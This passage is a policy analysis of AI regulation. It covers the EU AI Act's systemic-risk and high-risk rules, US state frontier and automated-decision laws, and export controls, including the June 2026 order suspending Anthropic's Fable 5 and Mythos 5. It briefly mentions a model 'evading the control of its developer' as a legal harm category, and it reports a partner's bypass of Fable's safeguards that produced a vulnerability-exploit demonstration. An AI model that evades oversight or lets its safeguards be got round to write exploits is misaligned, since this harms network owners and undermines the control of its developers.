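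The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. *Annex XIII*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists criteria that include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the model's reach. The Act presumes that reach is high once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the Union. This criterion is the closest the model rules come to a use trigger, but it depends on the number of business users, regardless of how they use the model. A developer with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months.

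The Commission can override the result of the compute count in either direction. Article 51, as published on the AI Act Service Desk, also lets it change the threshold as training methods improve. This makes the European trigger more flexible than a fixed number, though every correction still concerns the model rather than its use.

Once a model is in the class, its developer must evaluate it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025. The European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce them a year later, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

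### Whether developers must look for surveillance risks

The Act gives little detail on how to carry out these duties, so the Commission had independent experts draft a voluntary Code of Practice, which came out in July 2025. Developers that sign it can use it to show compliance. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Developers that don't sign must meet the Act's requirements in some other way.

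The safety chapter names four systemic risks that signatories must always assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents
- loss of human control over the model
- cyberattack
- harmful manipulation.

This list closely resembles Google's framework. But the Code also requires signatories to look for systemic risks beyond these four, considering public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. For instance, a signatory must consider whether its model could damage privacy or free expression on a large scale.

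Any duty to act then depends on the Act's definition of systemic risk, which has three conditions. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant effect on the Union, and be able to spread widely through products built on the model. Mass surveillance easily meets the second condition and probably the third. The first is an obstacle because the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and models far below that level can sort posts by political leaning.

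A developer could reach the opposite conclusion about surveillance software. If building a national interception platform like Mali's requires a very strong coding model, the surveillance risk may well be specific to advanced capabilities. Scale could also matter, since a stronger model might run an entire investigation for which a weaker one needs constant help. The Code allows developers to make these arguments but does not include them itself.

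The Commission's news item on enforcement lists "threats to fundamental rights" alongside the four named risks. This suggests that officials expect developers to take rights seriously, but a news item cannot change the statutory definition. The AI Office could settle the matter by telling a developer that its risk assessment is inadequate because it ignored surveillance. Until then, developers have a respectable legal argument for leaving surveillance out.

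### Uses that the EU bans

The Act's use rules begin with the bans in Article 5. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's page *Prohibited practices* confirms that the first eight have been in place since 2 February 2025. INNOQ's *Prohibited AI Practices* lists manipulation, social scoring, real-time biometric surveillance, and "predictive policing based solely on profiling" among them.

Several of the bans are narrow. Police may still scan faces in public in real time to find a missing person or prevent a terrorist attack, if national law permits it and they get authorisation. They may also predict who will commit a crime if the prediction draws on verifiable facts about criminal activity as well as a profile of the person. Another ban covers systems that infer someone's politics or religion from biometric data, such as a face or voice. It would not cover a model that infers the same things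 from written social media posts, because those aren't biometric data.

The penalties are the Act's highest. A company can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to *Chapter II*, an independent guide to the Act. But each member state decides whether and how much to fine its own public authorities, so a police force may face a much smaller fine than its supplier, or none.

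### Policing, migration and elections

The high-risk list is the next tier below the bans. Providers of listed systems must manage risks, use suitable data, keep technical records, and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Deployers must follow the instructions and assign competent staff to oversee the systems. Public bodies must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most high-risk systems.

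The full list, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* reproduces, has five entries for law enforcement:

- assessing someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime
- polygraphs and similar tools
- judging how reliable evidence is
- assessing someone's risk of offending, where this does not rest solely on profiling
- profiling people while detecting, investigating or prosecuting crimes.

The four migration entries cover polygraphs, risk assessments of people who enter or want to enter, help with asylum, visa and residence applications, and the identification of people at borders. Checks of travel documents are exempt. The European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* page explains that people in these procedures are often vulnerable and depend on the authorities' decisions.

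In the Commission's draft examples for police, whether a system is high-risk depends heavily on whether its output concerns an identifiable person. The AI Act Service Desk classifies as high-risk a system that analyses nearby sex offenders' movements and past crimes to identify possible suspects after a child goes missing. It does not classify as high-risk a crime-linkage system that compares police reports, including suspects' physical traits and socio-demographic details, to find crimes with the same offender, because that system produces hypotheses about crimes rather than a profile of one person. Number-plate readers are also excluded because they identify vehicles, although the Commission concedes that later use of the data could reveal people's travel patterns.

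This line is easy to apply but also easy to get around. A police force could let one system link the crimes and have an officer attach a name to each series. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* page deals well with a similar problem in court software. It describes a tool that sorts facts, finds similar cases and drafts text for a judgment, and says the provider must classify the combined system rather than each module. If the Commission took the same approach to policing, a supplier would gain nothing by splitting a profiling system into harmless-looking parts.

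The list covers systems intended to influence the result of an election or how people vote. The European Commission's *Recital 62* gives undue outside interference with the right to vote as one reason. Under the draft, a party's chatbot for persuading voters is high-risk, as is a chatbot that recommends the party closest to a voter's views. Software that drafts slogans for a party to review or predicts which past donors will give again is not high-risk. The draft therefore covers the kind of conversation that changed opinions in the persuasion experiments, but not the office work on which the "Dark Clark" operators spent most of their time with ChatGPT.

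In *Intentionality Unlocked*, the European Partnership for Democracy (EPD), a network of democracy-support groups, welcomes the draft as broader than it had expected. Its main worry is the requirement that a provider intend to influence voters. It points to analytics like those of Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that used Facebook data to profile voters. A provider can present such a system as research even if its results go straight into targeted messages. EPD proposes that the classification depend on whether the output feeds into voter-facing activity. This would be an improvement, because it takes into account how the campaign uses the output as well as what the software company says it is for.

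### When a usage policy decides the legal category

A general-purpose chatbot has no single intended purpose, so the European Commission's draft guidelines base its classification on how its provider presents it. A system counts as high-risk if its terms, usage policy and marketing present it as broadly applicable and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Forbidding such uses in the terms is not enough if the company's examples or sales material promote them.

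This gives usage policies a legal effect they otherwise lack. Anthropic's ban on using Claude to suggest whom police should investigate would help it argue that suspect profiling is outside Claude's intended purpose. But Anthropic permits asylum recommendations subject to human review, which would make it harder to argue the same about asylum, because help with asylum applications is on the list. Removing the ban on personalised voter targeting in November 2026 may also have made it harder for Anthropic to argue that its policy excludes election influence. A company that loosens its policy to win customers could therefore take on regulatory duties.

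The draft has a separate safeguard test for chatbots and elections. According to EPD, a chatbot stays outside the high-risk category if it clearly declines to give voting advice or gives only neutral facts about elections. A chatbot without such safeguards may count as a voter-advice tool. EPD complains that the rule is hard to find in the draft and that its scope is unclear. The Commission was due to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

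A customer who ignores the terms of use can take on the provider's duties. If a police force turns a general chatbot whose terms exclude policing into a profiling system, the force becomes the provider of a high-risk system. Under the amended Act, a developer that clearly ruled out such a change does not have to hand over its technical documentation, so the force would have to prove that the system meets the requirements without the records it needs. A law-abiding force would probably buy a system made for police work instead, but one that hid what it was doing would face this problem only if a regulator found out.

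### The postponement and its exceptions

None of the high-risk duties apply yet. They were due in August 2026 for the uses on the list, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI that serves as a safety component in products such as lifts and medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The amendment attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow national preparations. These are fair reasons, since a provider can hardly prove that it meets an unfinished standard. But in the meantime, people whom police and border agencies assess with AI go without the protection of these duties.

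The delay is longer than 16 months for many systems. A system already on the market on 2 December 2027 has to comply only if its provider later makes significant changes to its design. The exemption covers the type of system rather than each copy, so a company that sells one unit in November 2027 can keep selling identical units afterwards under the old rules.

Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes. Systems intended for private customers, including most political campaigns, have no such deadline. An old campaign tool could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules for as long as its design stays the same, although language-model products change so often that few are likely to qualify for long. Because of the delay, the duties will also start too late for France's presidential election in spring 2027.

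### A use rule that lawmakers added within a year

The amendment that postponed the high-risk duties also bans AI systems that make intimate images of real people without their consent. Public anger in early 2026 over nude images made with the chatbot Grok prompted the ban, according to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026). Members of the European Parliament proposed it in March, according to the Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* press release. Negotiators agreed on it on 7 May, and it has applied since 2 December.

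It moved quickly partly because a suitable bill was already under way. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) recounts that the Commission had proposed the amendment five months before the May deal, to simplify the rules for business. The harm was also easy to explain and had few defenders. The Commission's annual review identified a possible gap in the law on such images, according to *The European Commission has published an annual report on its review* (2026), but negotiators had already agreed to fill that gap when the notice appeared in June.

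The ban treats deployers and providers differently. A deployer breaks it by using any AI system for the purpose of making such material, even if the system's maker intended something else. Accidental results don't count. For a provider, the rule is

banned if *I* or (*F* and not *S*)

where *I* means that producing the material is the system's intended purpose, *F* that the system's design or capabilities make it a foreseeable and reproducible result without significant technical changes, and *S* that the provider has reasonable and adequate safeguards. A company that sells an undressing app fails on *I*. A company with a general image generator fails only if users can readily produce the images and it has not done enough to stop them.

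The second part is a useful combination of the two kinds of trigger. It takes account of what the system can do but targets one harmful use. The amendment expressly leaves providers free to develop the technical ability to manipulate images. They must filter requests, check outputs or otherwise prevent this misuse, and correct failures that users report. For open-source releases, the corrective measures need only be reasonable in light of how the provider distributes the system. That is realistic for files that a developer cannot recall, but it makes the rule weaker for those releases.

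Lawmakers could not simply copy this rule for surveillance. A filter can detect a nude image in a model's output, although it cannot detect whether the person consented. A table of people's political leanings looks the same whoever ordered it, so requiring safeguards would push the developer towards checking who the customer is. The part of the rule that covers deployers would be easier to apply to surveillance because it depends only on purpose, but it would still require someone able to investigate the deployer.

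The new ban does not cover intimate images of adults who consent, and good safeguards can protect a provider. *Chapter II* therefore goes too far when it says that no documentation or consent can make a banned practice lawful.

### The exclusion for military and national security uses

Article 2 of the Act, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, exempts AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption applies whether a public agency or a private contractor does the work. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* page describes it more narrowly, as covering systems "exclusively designed" for such purposes. Because the legal text also covers use, an intelligence agency that buys a commercial system designed for offices and uses it only for national security is outside the Act.

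The national security exclusion removes the Act's bans as well as its high-risk duties. The Act therefore does not prohibit an agency working only on national security from scoring citizens' loyalty or scanning every face at a demonstration. The AI Office could not stop such practices, though other law might still prohibit them, including national constitutions and the European Convention on Human Rights.

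The AI Act exempts "national security" but regulates law enforcement, which it defines to include preventing threats to "public security". The boundary is unclear, since a plan to bomb a railway station threatens both. Verfassungsblog, a forum on constitutional law, argues that this unclear boundary could limit the exemption in practice, and that the exemption conflicts with the EU Court of Justice's case law. In 2020 the court held that EU privacy law still applied when governments made telephone companies retain data or hand it over for national security. A future ruling might similarly bring some private contractors back under the AI Act. For now, a government has an incentive to describe a borderline project as national security.

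The exclusion refers to AI systems, so a developer that sells a model on the open market still has the same duties for that model, regardless of which agencies buy it. The developer must still test for biological or cyber risks but doesn't have to find out what an intelligence agency does with the model.

### One model and three deployers

Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations and sells access to it in Europe. Three customers each use the model to build a system that reads social media posts. A police force wants to flag users who may be joining extremist groups, an intelligence agency wants to find people working for a foreign government, and a political campaign wants to choose who sees its advertisements.

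In all three cases, the developer must notify the Commission, assess the model's systemic risks and reduce them, but the customers' positions differ greatly.

| | Police force | Intelligence agency | Political campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices (Article 5) | Apply since 2 February 2025 | Do not apply | Apply since 2 February 2025 |
| High-risk entry (Article 6 and Annex III) | Point 6(e), profiling in criminal investigations, from 2 December 2027 | None | Point 8(b), influencing elections, from 2 December 2027 |
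| System already in use on that date | Must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest | No duty | No duty unless its design changes significantly |
| Prior assessment of effects on rights (Article 27) | Required once the high-risk duties apply | Not required | Not normally required |
| Telling people that they face AI (Article 50) | Since 2 August 2026, with an exemption for lawful crime detection | Not required | Since 2 August 2026, if voters talk to a chatbot |

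The police force is formally subject to the most rules, but until December 2027 the only one likely to affect this project is the ban on predicting crime solely from profiles. The force can probably avoid that ban by basing its flags partly on verifiable facts. Data protection law applies to the force both before and after that date. The campaign must already follow the separate regulation on political advertising, whose consent rules are stricter than any in the AI Act.

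The intelligence agency has no duties under the Act, although it may hold the most data and can act in secret. It would lose this exemption if the system no longer served only national security, for example if the agency let police detectives use it to investigate burglaries. Outsiders would have trouble discovering this, because intelligence agencies rarely disclose who uses their software.

Supervision would also be divided. The AI Office oversees the developer's model, a national authority oversees the police force's system, and another may oversee the campaign's. According to the August enforcement notice, the AI Office supervises systems as well as models when the same provider offers both, so it would have a larger role if the campaign used the developer's own chatbot. National bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as a discrimination watchdog, can request records through the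 regulators, which gives them a way to examine the police system without having to persuade the force to cooperate.

### Catastrophic harm in the American frontier statutes

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (additional training that adapts a model). The model in the example above would fall below this threshold. Developers of models above it must follow rules on transparency and incident reporting, and those who also exceed the law's revenue threshold have the heaviest duties.

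Most of these duties concern "catastrophic risk", which has a two-part definition. First, the model must contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Second, the incident must involve the model doing at least one of the following:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
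- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that is already public in a similar form, and it excludes lawful activity of the federal government.

A state might use a frontier model to compile files on 25 million people, the number of SIM cards that Mali's platform covers. The files would intrude on privacy, and some people might lose jobs or stop going to meetings. But without deaths or property damage, the programme would not meet the first part of the definition. If security forces then used the files to find and kill 60 members of an opposition group in one night, the programme would meet the casualty threshold but still not the second part, because the model only sorted records and human officers did the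 killing.

An AI agent that broke into thousands of phones without supervision would come closer to being covered by SB 53, because the break-in could count as a cyberattack. The harm would still have to include more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage, and a stolen message archive is hard to value as property. The exclusion would also apply if a federal agency ran the programme lawfully. A developer could still assess surveillance voluntarily, but SB 53 creates no incentive to do so.

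New York's RAISE Act originally defined catastrophic harm as at least 100 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would bring it closer to California's law. The amended act uses California's thresholds for compute, revenue and catastrophic harm, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, where California generally allows 15 days, and it creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Faster reporting would be valuable after a biological or cyber incident, but it makes no difference to the surveillance programme, which isn't an incident under either law.

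The third of these statutes is SB 315 in Illinois.

### American rules on automated decisions

Other state laws are triggered by use. Colorado's 2024 act regulates AI that plays a substantial part in "consequential" decisions about education, jobs, loans, housing, insurance, health care, legal services and essential government services. It has no compute threshold, so it could cover a landlord who screens tenants with a small, old model but not a laboratory with the most powerful model, if that model isn't used for such decisions. The 2024 text requires developers and deployers to take reasonable care against discrimination, and gives people a chance to correct wrong data and appeal. After complaints from industry, legislators postponed the start from February to June 2026, and they reconsidered the text in 2026.

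Colorado's use-triggered law covers harms that SB 53 does not, but policing is not on its list of decisions. It also depends on a decision about someone, so it doesn't easily cover a secret file that nobody has yet used to refuse a loan or a job. A surveillance programme could therefore fall outside this use trigger as well.

A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 comes closer. It forbids government bodies to use AI for social scoring, and restricts their use of AI to identify people from biometric data or images gathered from public sources without consent, where this would infringe those people's legal rights. A Texas agency that matched protesters' faces with online photographs might therefore break the law however weak its model was. The same agency could probably use AI to sort the protesters' written posts, because the biometric rule, much like Europe's, doesn't cover text.

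A memorandum that the White House budget office issued in April 2025 requires federal agencies to follow minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train its operators and give affected people a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the system. The trigger is again the use, so a small model that helps choose whom to investigate could qualify.

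The memorandum does not cover national security systems, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement. The pattern for the three deployers would therefore be similar in the United States. A federal police agency would have to follow the memorandum, an intelligence agency would follow the separate national security rules, and a campaign would be subject only to election, privacy and consumer law. Because the memorandum is an executive branch instruction to itself, a later administration can rewrite it without Congress, as the current administration did with its predecessor's version.

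### Federal bills and pre-emption

Congress has considered both kinds of trigger. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to submit them to a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Unlike SB 53, the bill includes a significant erosion of civil liberties among the harms the programme should cover. A compute trigger can therefore lead to scrutiny of harms other than deaths and property damage, though it is unclear how a laboratory would test a model for an erosion of civil liberties.

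The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, by contrast, would stop law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying personal data that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain, whatever software they use to analyse it. The House passed it by 219 votes to 199 in April 2024, but the Senate did not vote on it before that Congress ended. The Act would probably do more than any frontier statute to limit the profiling of Americans, because it would cut off much of the data.

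Pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law, could remove many of the existing rules. In 2025 the House approved a ten-year halt to enforcing most state laws on AI models, AI systems and automated decisions. The halt would have covered both frontier statutes and laws like Colorado's. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it.

President Trump then tried to achieve part of this by executive order in December 2025. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, threatened to withhold some broadband funding, and asked for a proposal to send to Congress. He also criticised Colorado's act by name in the order. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so these laws stay in force unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down.

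If Congress overrode only the state rules on frontier developers, people could still appeal against an automated refusal of a job or a loan. A statute as broad as the 2025 House text would also remove that right, and a federal compute threshold would not replace it.

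## Export controls on models and surveillance technology

Most of these laws don't apply to a foreign intelligence service that uses an American or European product in its own country. Export law can still affect the service, because the seller may need a government licence to export the product. Export officials also have decades of experience combining capability and use triggers, which AI rules mostly keep separate.

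They start from a list of items, such as machine tools or encryption software, that need a licence for certain destinations. They then add end-use controls, which depend on what the buyer is or will do and can cover items that aren't on the list. With *i* for the item, *c* for the destination country and the earlier notation for the rest, an exporter needs a licence if

(*i*, *c*) is on the list, or (*d*, *p*) ∈ *L* and the exporter knows it.

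The first condition resembles a capability trigger, since officials list items for what they can do. The second is a use trigger that also depends on the seller's knowledge. American rules treat a seller as knowing about a use if it is aware that the use is highly probable, so it can't protect itself by ignoring obvious signs. The government can also give the seller this knowledge directly. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this by notifying an individual company, in an "is informed" letter, that certain sales now need a licence.

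### Interception tools, spyware and police equipment

Many countries base their lists on the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 states, including Russia, agree by consensus which weapons and dual-use goods to control. Dual-use goods have both civilian and military uses. Each state then writes the agreed entries into its own law. Between 2012 and 2019 the members agreed on several entries for surveillance technology, including

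- equipment that intercepts mobile phone traffic over the air
- systems that extract and search traffic on a national internet backbone and map people's contacts
- tools for creating, delivering or controlling spyware and other "intrusion software"
- police software that searches records from phone companies and then maps a target's contacts or tracks their movements.

Security researchers objected that the entry on intrusion tools would also hinder people who test networks to find and fix flaws. The US shelved its first, 2015 version of the rule, and the members narrowed the entry in 2017. American controls based on the entry took effect only in 2022. Most of these entries now cover only products designed for the listed job, which protects makers of ordinary software but leaves out a general-purpose language model that can do part of that job.

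Article 5 of Regulation 2021/821 added an end-use rule for cyber-surveillance items that aren't on the European Union's export control list. Exporters need a licence for these items if the authorities have told them that the items may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. Exporters that learn of such a purpose through their own checks must notify the authorities, who then decide whether the export needs a licence.

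This rule is close to what the frontier statutes lack, because it concerns repression and has no threshold for deaths or property damage. But it covers only cyber-surveillance items, which must be "specially designed" to enable covert surveillance of people. A European developer that sold a secret police force access to an ordinary chatbot could therefore argue that Article 5 did not apply, even if it knew what the force was doing. The argument would be weaker if the developer had adapted the product for the police.

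American crime-control rules require a licence to send certain police equipment, from handcuffs to polygraphs and voice-identification systems, to all but close allies. Officials consider the buyer government's human rights record when deciding whether to grant one. The US rule on military intelligence depends much less on the item. It requires a licence for anything under BIS's jurisdiction, even an office computer, if the seller knows it is for a military intelligence agency in certain countries, including China and Russia. A related rule bars Americans from supporting those agencies without a licence, even if they deliver no controlled item.

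The support rule could cover an AI developer that knowingly ran a hosted model for Chinese military intelligence. It would not cover most of the Chinese users whom Anthropic and OpenAI caught, because police forces and civilian security bureaus are not military agencies. In July 2024 BIS proposed controls on exports to civilian intelligence and security services in certain countries, which would close part of that gap.

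### The January 2025 rule on model weights

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration put AI models on the US export control list for the first time. Its AI Diffusion Rule covered the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but exempted open-weight models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy of the model. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the rule's aim as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying buyers who accept security conditions.

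Exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May the Trump administration announced it was withdrawing the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation". BIS said it would not enforce the rule while preparing a replacement, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*.

The rule would have done little about surveillance even if it had survived. A foreign police force can use a hosted model, whose weights never leave the developer's servers, or download an open-weight model, which the rule exempted. Llama 3.1 8B, the model named in the "Peer Review" code, also took less than 1% of the threshold amount of compute to train. The rule was suited to a different danger, that a hostile state might copy a developer's best model from a foreign data centre.

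### The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, while Mythos had fewer and was available only to vetted organisations for defensive work. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about both models.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered access by any foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", including the company's own foreign staff. Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer in a suit against the order, says in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

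Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans. A payment card or an internet address does not reveal citizenship. A Canadian engineer in Chicago counted as foreign on a temporary visa but not with permanent residence. If 100 million foreigners tried to use a model, even an identity check that wrongly passed only one in a thousand would give 100,000 of them access without a licence.

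Business customers had a similar problem. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that a company's internal software might automatically send requests to a controlled model, so a foreign employee could use the model without logging in to it.

#### The legal instrument

Bloomberg published the "is informed" letter on 16 June. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for it. One was section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries of concern. The other was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

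The first ground fits the order badly. It is a use trigger for certain buyers in certain countries, but the order applied to a nurse in Norway as much as to a Russian military agency. In the earlier notation, the order required a licence whenever

*m* ∈ {Fable 5, Mythos 5} and *d* is foreign,

with no condition on the purpose *p*. Commerce had used the authority of an end-use rule to impose something much closer to a capability rule. Mayer Brown accepts that the risk from foreign military intelligence had a factual basis, given the models' reported hacking skills, but calls a worldwide requirement on those grounds unprecedented.

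The second ground has its own difficulty because the act requires Commerce to go through interagency review and public notice before it identifies an emerging technology. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), two Democratic and two Republican House members asked whether Commerce had done so.

#### The stated reason

The letter to Anthropic did not give details of the security concern. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, publicly gave the government's account. He said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way past Fable's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon operable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, reports this account and says the partner was reportedly Amazon, a major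 investor in Anthropic.

Anthropic confirmed Amazon's role but disagreed about the danger. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says Amazon's researchers prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. When Anthropic repeated the tests, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including Anthropic's small model Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese competitor Kimi K2.7.

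If those tests are right, the bypass gave attackers almost no help they could not have got elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but other laboratories could easily repeat a test on public models. The government could still have worried that a method that revealed minor flaws would later reveal serious ones. That worry would justify an urgent investigation and perhaps a short pause, but it does not explain why officials reportedly planned no similar controls on rival models with comparable hacking capabilities.

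#### How access returned

The controls were lifted in two stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) notes that this exemption included foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick had considered the risk of diversion and found the safeguards appropriate.

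The second letter in effect created a vetted-access programme in which the government approved who could take part without a licence. Unlike the June 12 order, it made access depend on more than the deployer's nationality. It did not mention Fable, so ordinary customers had to wait longer.

Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day. By then, the company had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming. Anthropic promised to give the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, quickly share information about serious bypasses, and provide staff and computing power for joint research.

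Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, had sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the government's authority. It dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The suit therefore produced no ruling on whether the order was lawful, and the government could use the same legal theory again.

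#### Criticism of the order

Much of the criticism concerned the process. The four House members asked what evidence and standards Commerce had used, whether other models had the same capability, and how a developer could get a restriction lifted. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government used such a blunt tool because it has no trusted, standard way to evaluate a model and choose a proportionate remedy. Anthropic itself supports a government power to block unsafe releases, but wants the law to set out a transparent process for using it.

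CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, also criticized the order, writing that it was meant to stop cyberattacks but hurt the people who defend networks and angered Europeans. Researchers had likewise objected that the Wassenaar entry on intrusion tools would hurt defenders, who need many of the same skills as attackers. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* warns that excessive controls encourage buyers to switch suppliers and other countries to develop alternatives. Probably few customers left for good in eighteen days, but foreign governments probably had time to start thinking about depending less on American models.

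R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects that every AI model has flaws that need patching, so a standard that treated any flaw as grounds for withdrawal could shut down the whole industry. Some critics also suspected a political motive. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department was still fighting Anthropic in court, publicly celebrated the order. His reaction supports the suspicion, but he did not issue the order, and Commerce reversed it within three weeks.

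Christakis takes a milder view in *The Anthropic episode*, arguing that the order may have reflected a genuine cybersecurity concern or a disproportionate reaction to one, but was not a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. Christakis seems right about the motive, because the order also shut out customers in every other country and most foreigners in the United States. Still, the effect on a European hospital that lost access would have been the same whatever the motive.

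The order was the most drastic export control yet imposed on a language model, but it left Anthropic's other models available throughout. The surveillance operators described in Anthropic's September report had used only those other models, so the order would not have interrupted any of them.

### Why an answer is not obviously an export

Export law developed around things that move, such as crates, blueprints and source code files. A foreign user of a hosted model sends a question and gets an answer, but the model itself does not move. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might be trying to control, and the legal case differs for each.

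Export control law fits model weights best because they are a technical item that can be copied. American rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country, so a control on weights could apply to Anthropic's foreign engineers. It would not affect ordinary users, who never receive the weights, but it might keep away some of the researchers needed to fix the model's safeguards.

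The second possibility is that the models' answers are controlled. The export regulations cover information required to develop, produce or use a controlled item, so a detailed answer about building such an item could itself be controlled technology. On this theory, control would depend on the content of each answer, and a recipe or a translation would not be controlled. But the June letter named the models and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone make.

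The third possibility is access itself, which the June order restricted. Mayer Brown points to BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Businesses have relied on those opinions for years, and BIS still had them on its website in June 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) likewise describes the order as extending controls from transfers of technology to mere usage.

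Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says Commerce might defend the expansion by arguing that a foreign laboratory with access alone could copy some of the technology through distillation. The essay counters with a comparison to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, the form that a computer runs, yet American rules do not treat giving object code to a foreigner inside the country as a deemed export. It is hard to see why the rules should treat possible distillation differently.

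The comparison is convincing for one person asking for help with a spreadsheet, but less so for the operators linked to Alibaba, whose 151 million exchanges with Claude could reveal much more than any single answer. A rule on large-scale extraction would address that danger without treating every foreign user as an exporter's customer.

Rozenshtein called the legal framework for the order plausible on its face, while the Harvard essay calls it novel and uncertain. They differ partly because Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June, the day before the letter became public, and had to guess which provisions Commerce was using. The letter's text made the government's position look weaker, because the military intelligence rule matched little of what the order did.

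### American rules on rented computing power

Congress was worried about remote access before Fable existed, mainly because Chinese companies could rent chips they were not allowed to buy. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explains that American rules have generally let data centres in places such as Southeast Asia sell computing time to Chinese customers, because the chips never go to China.

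BIS has begun to address remote access by attaching conditions to chip exports. When it relaxed its licensing policy on Nvidia's H200 chips for China in January 2026, it required exporters to describe how the receiving company would keep prohibited users from accessing the chips remotely, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Exporters must also list planned remote customers in certain countries. Military intelligence is among the prohibited uses.

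In November 2026 BIS (2026) announced a broader rule on remote access to advanced chips and servers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes it as an end-use control. The rule, which took effect on 19 November, requires exporters to get a licence to supply advanced chips for data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, including China.

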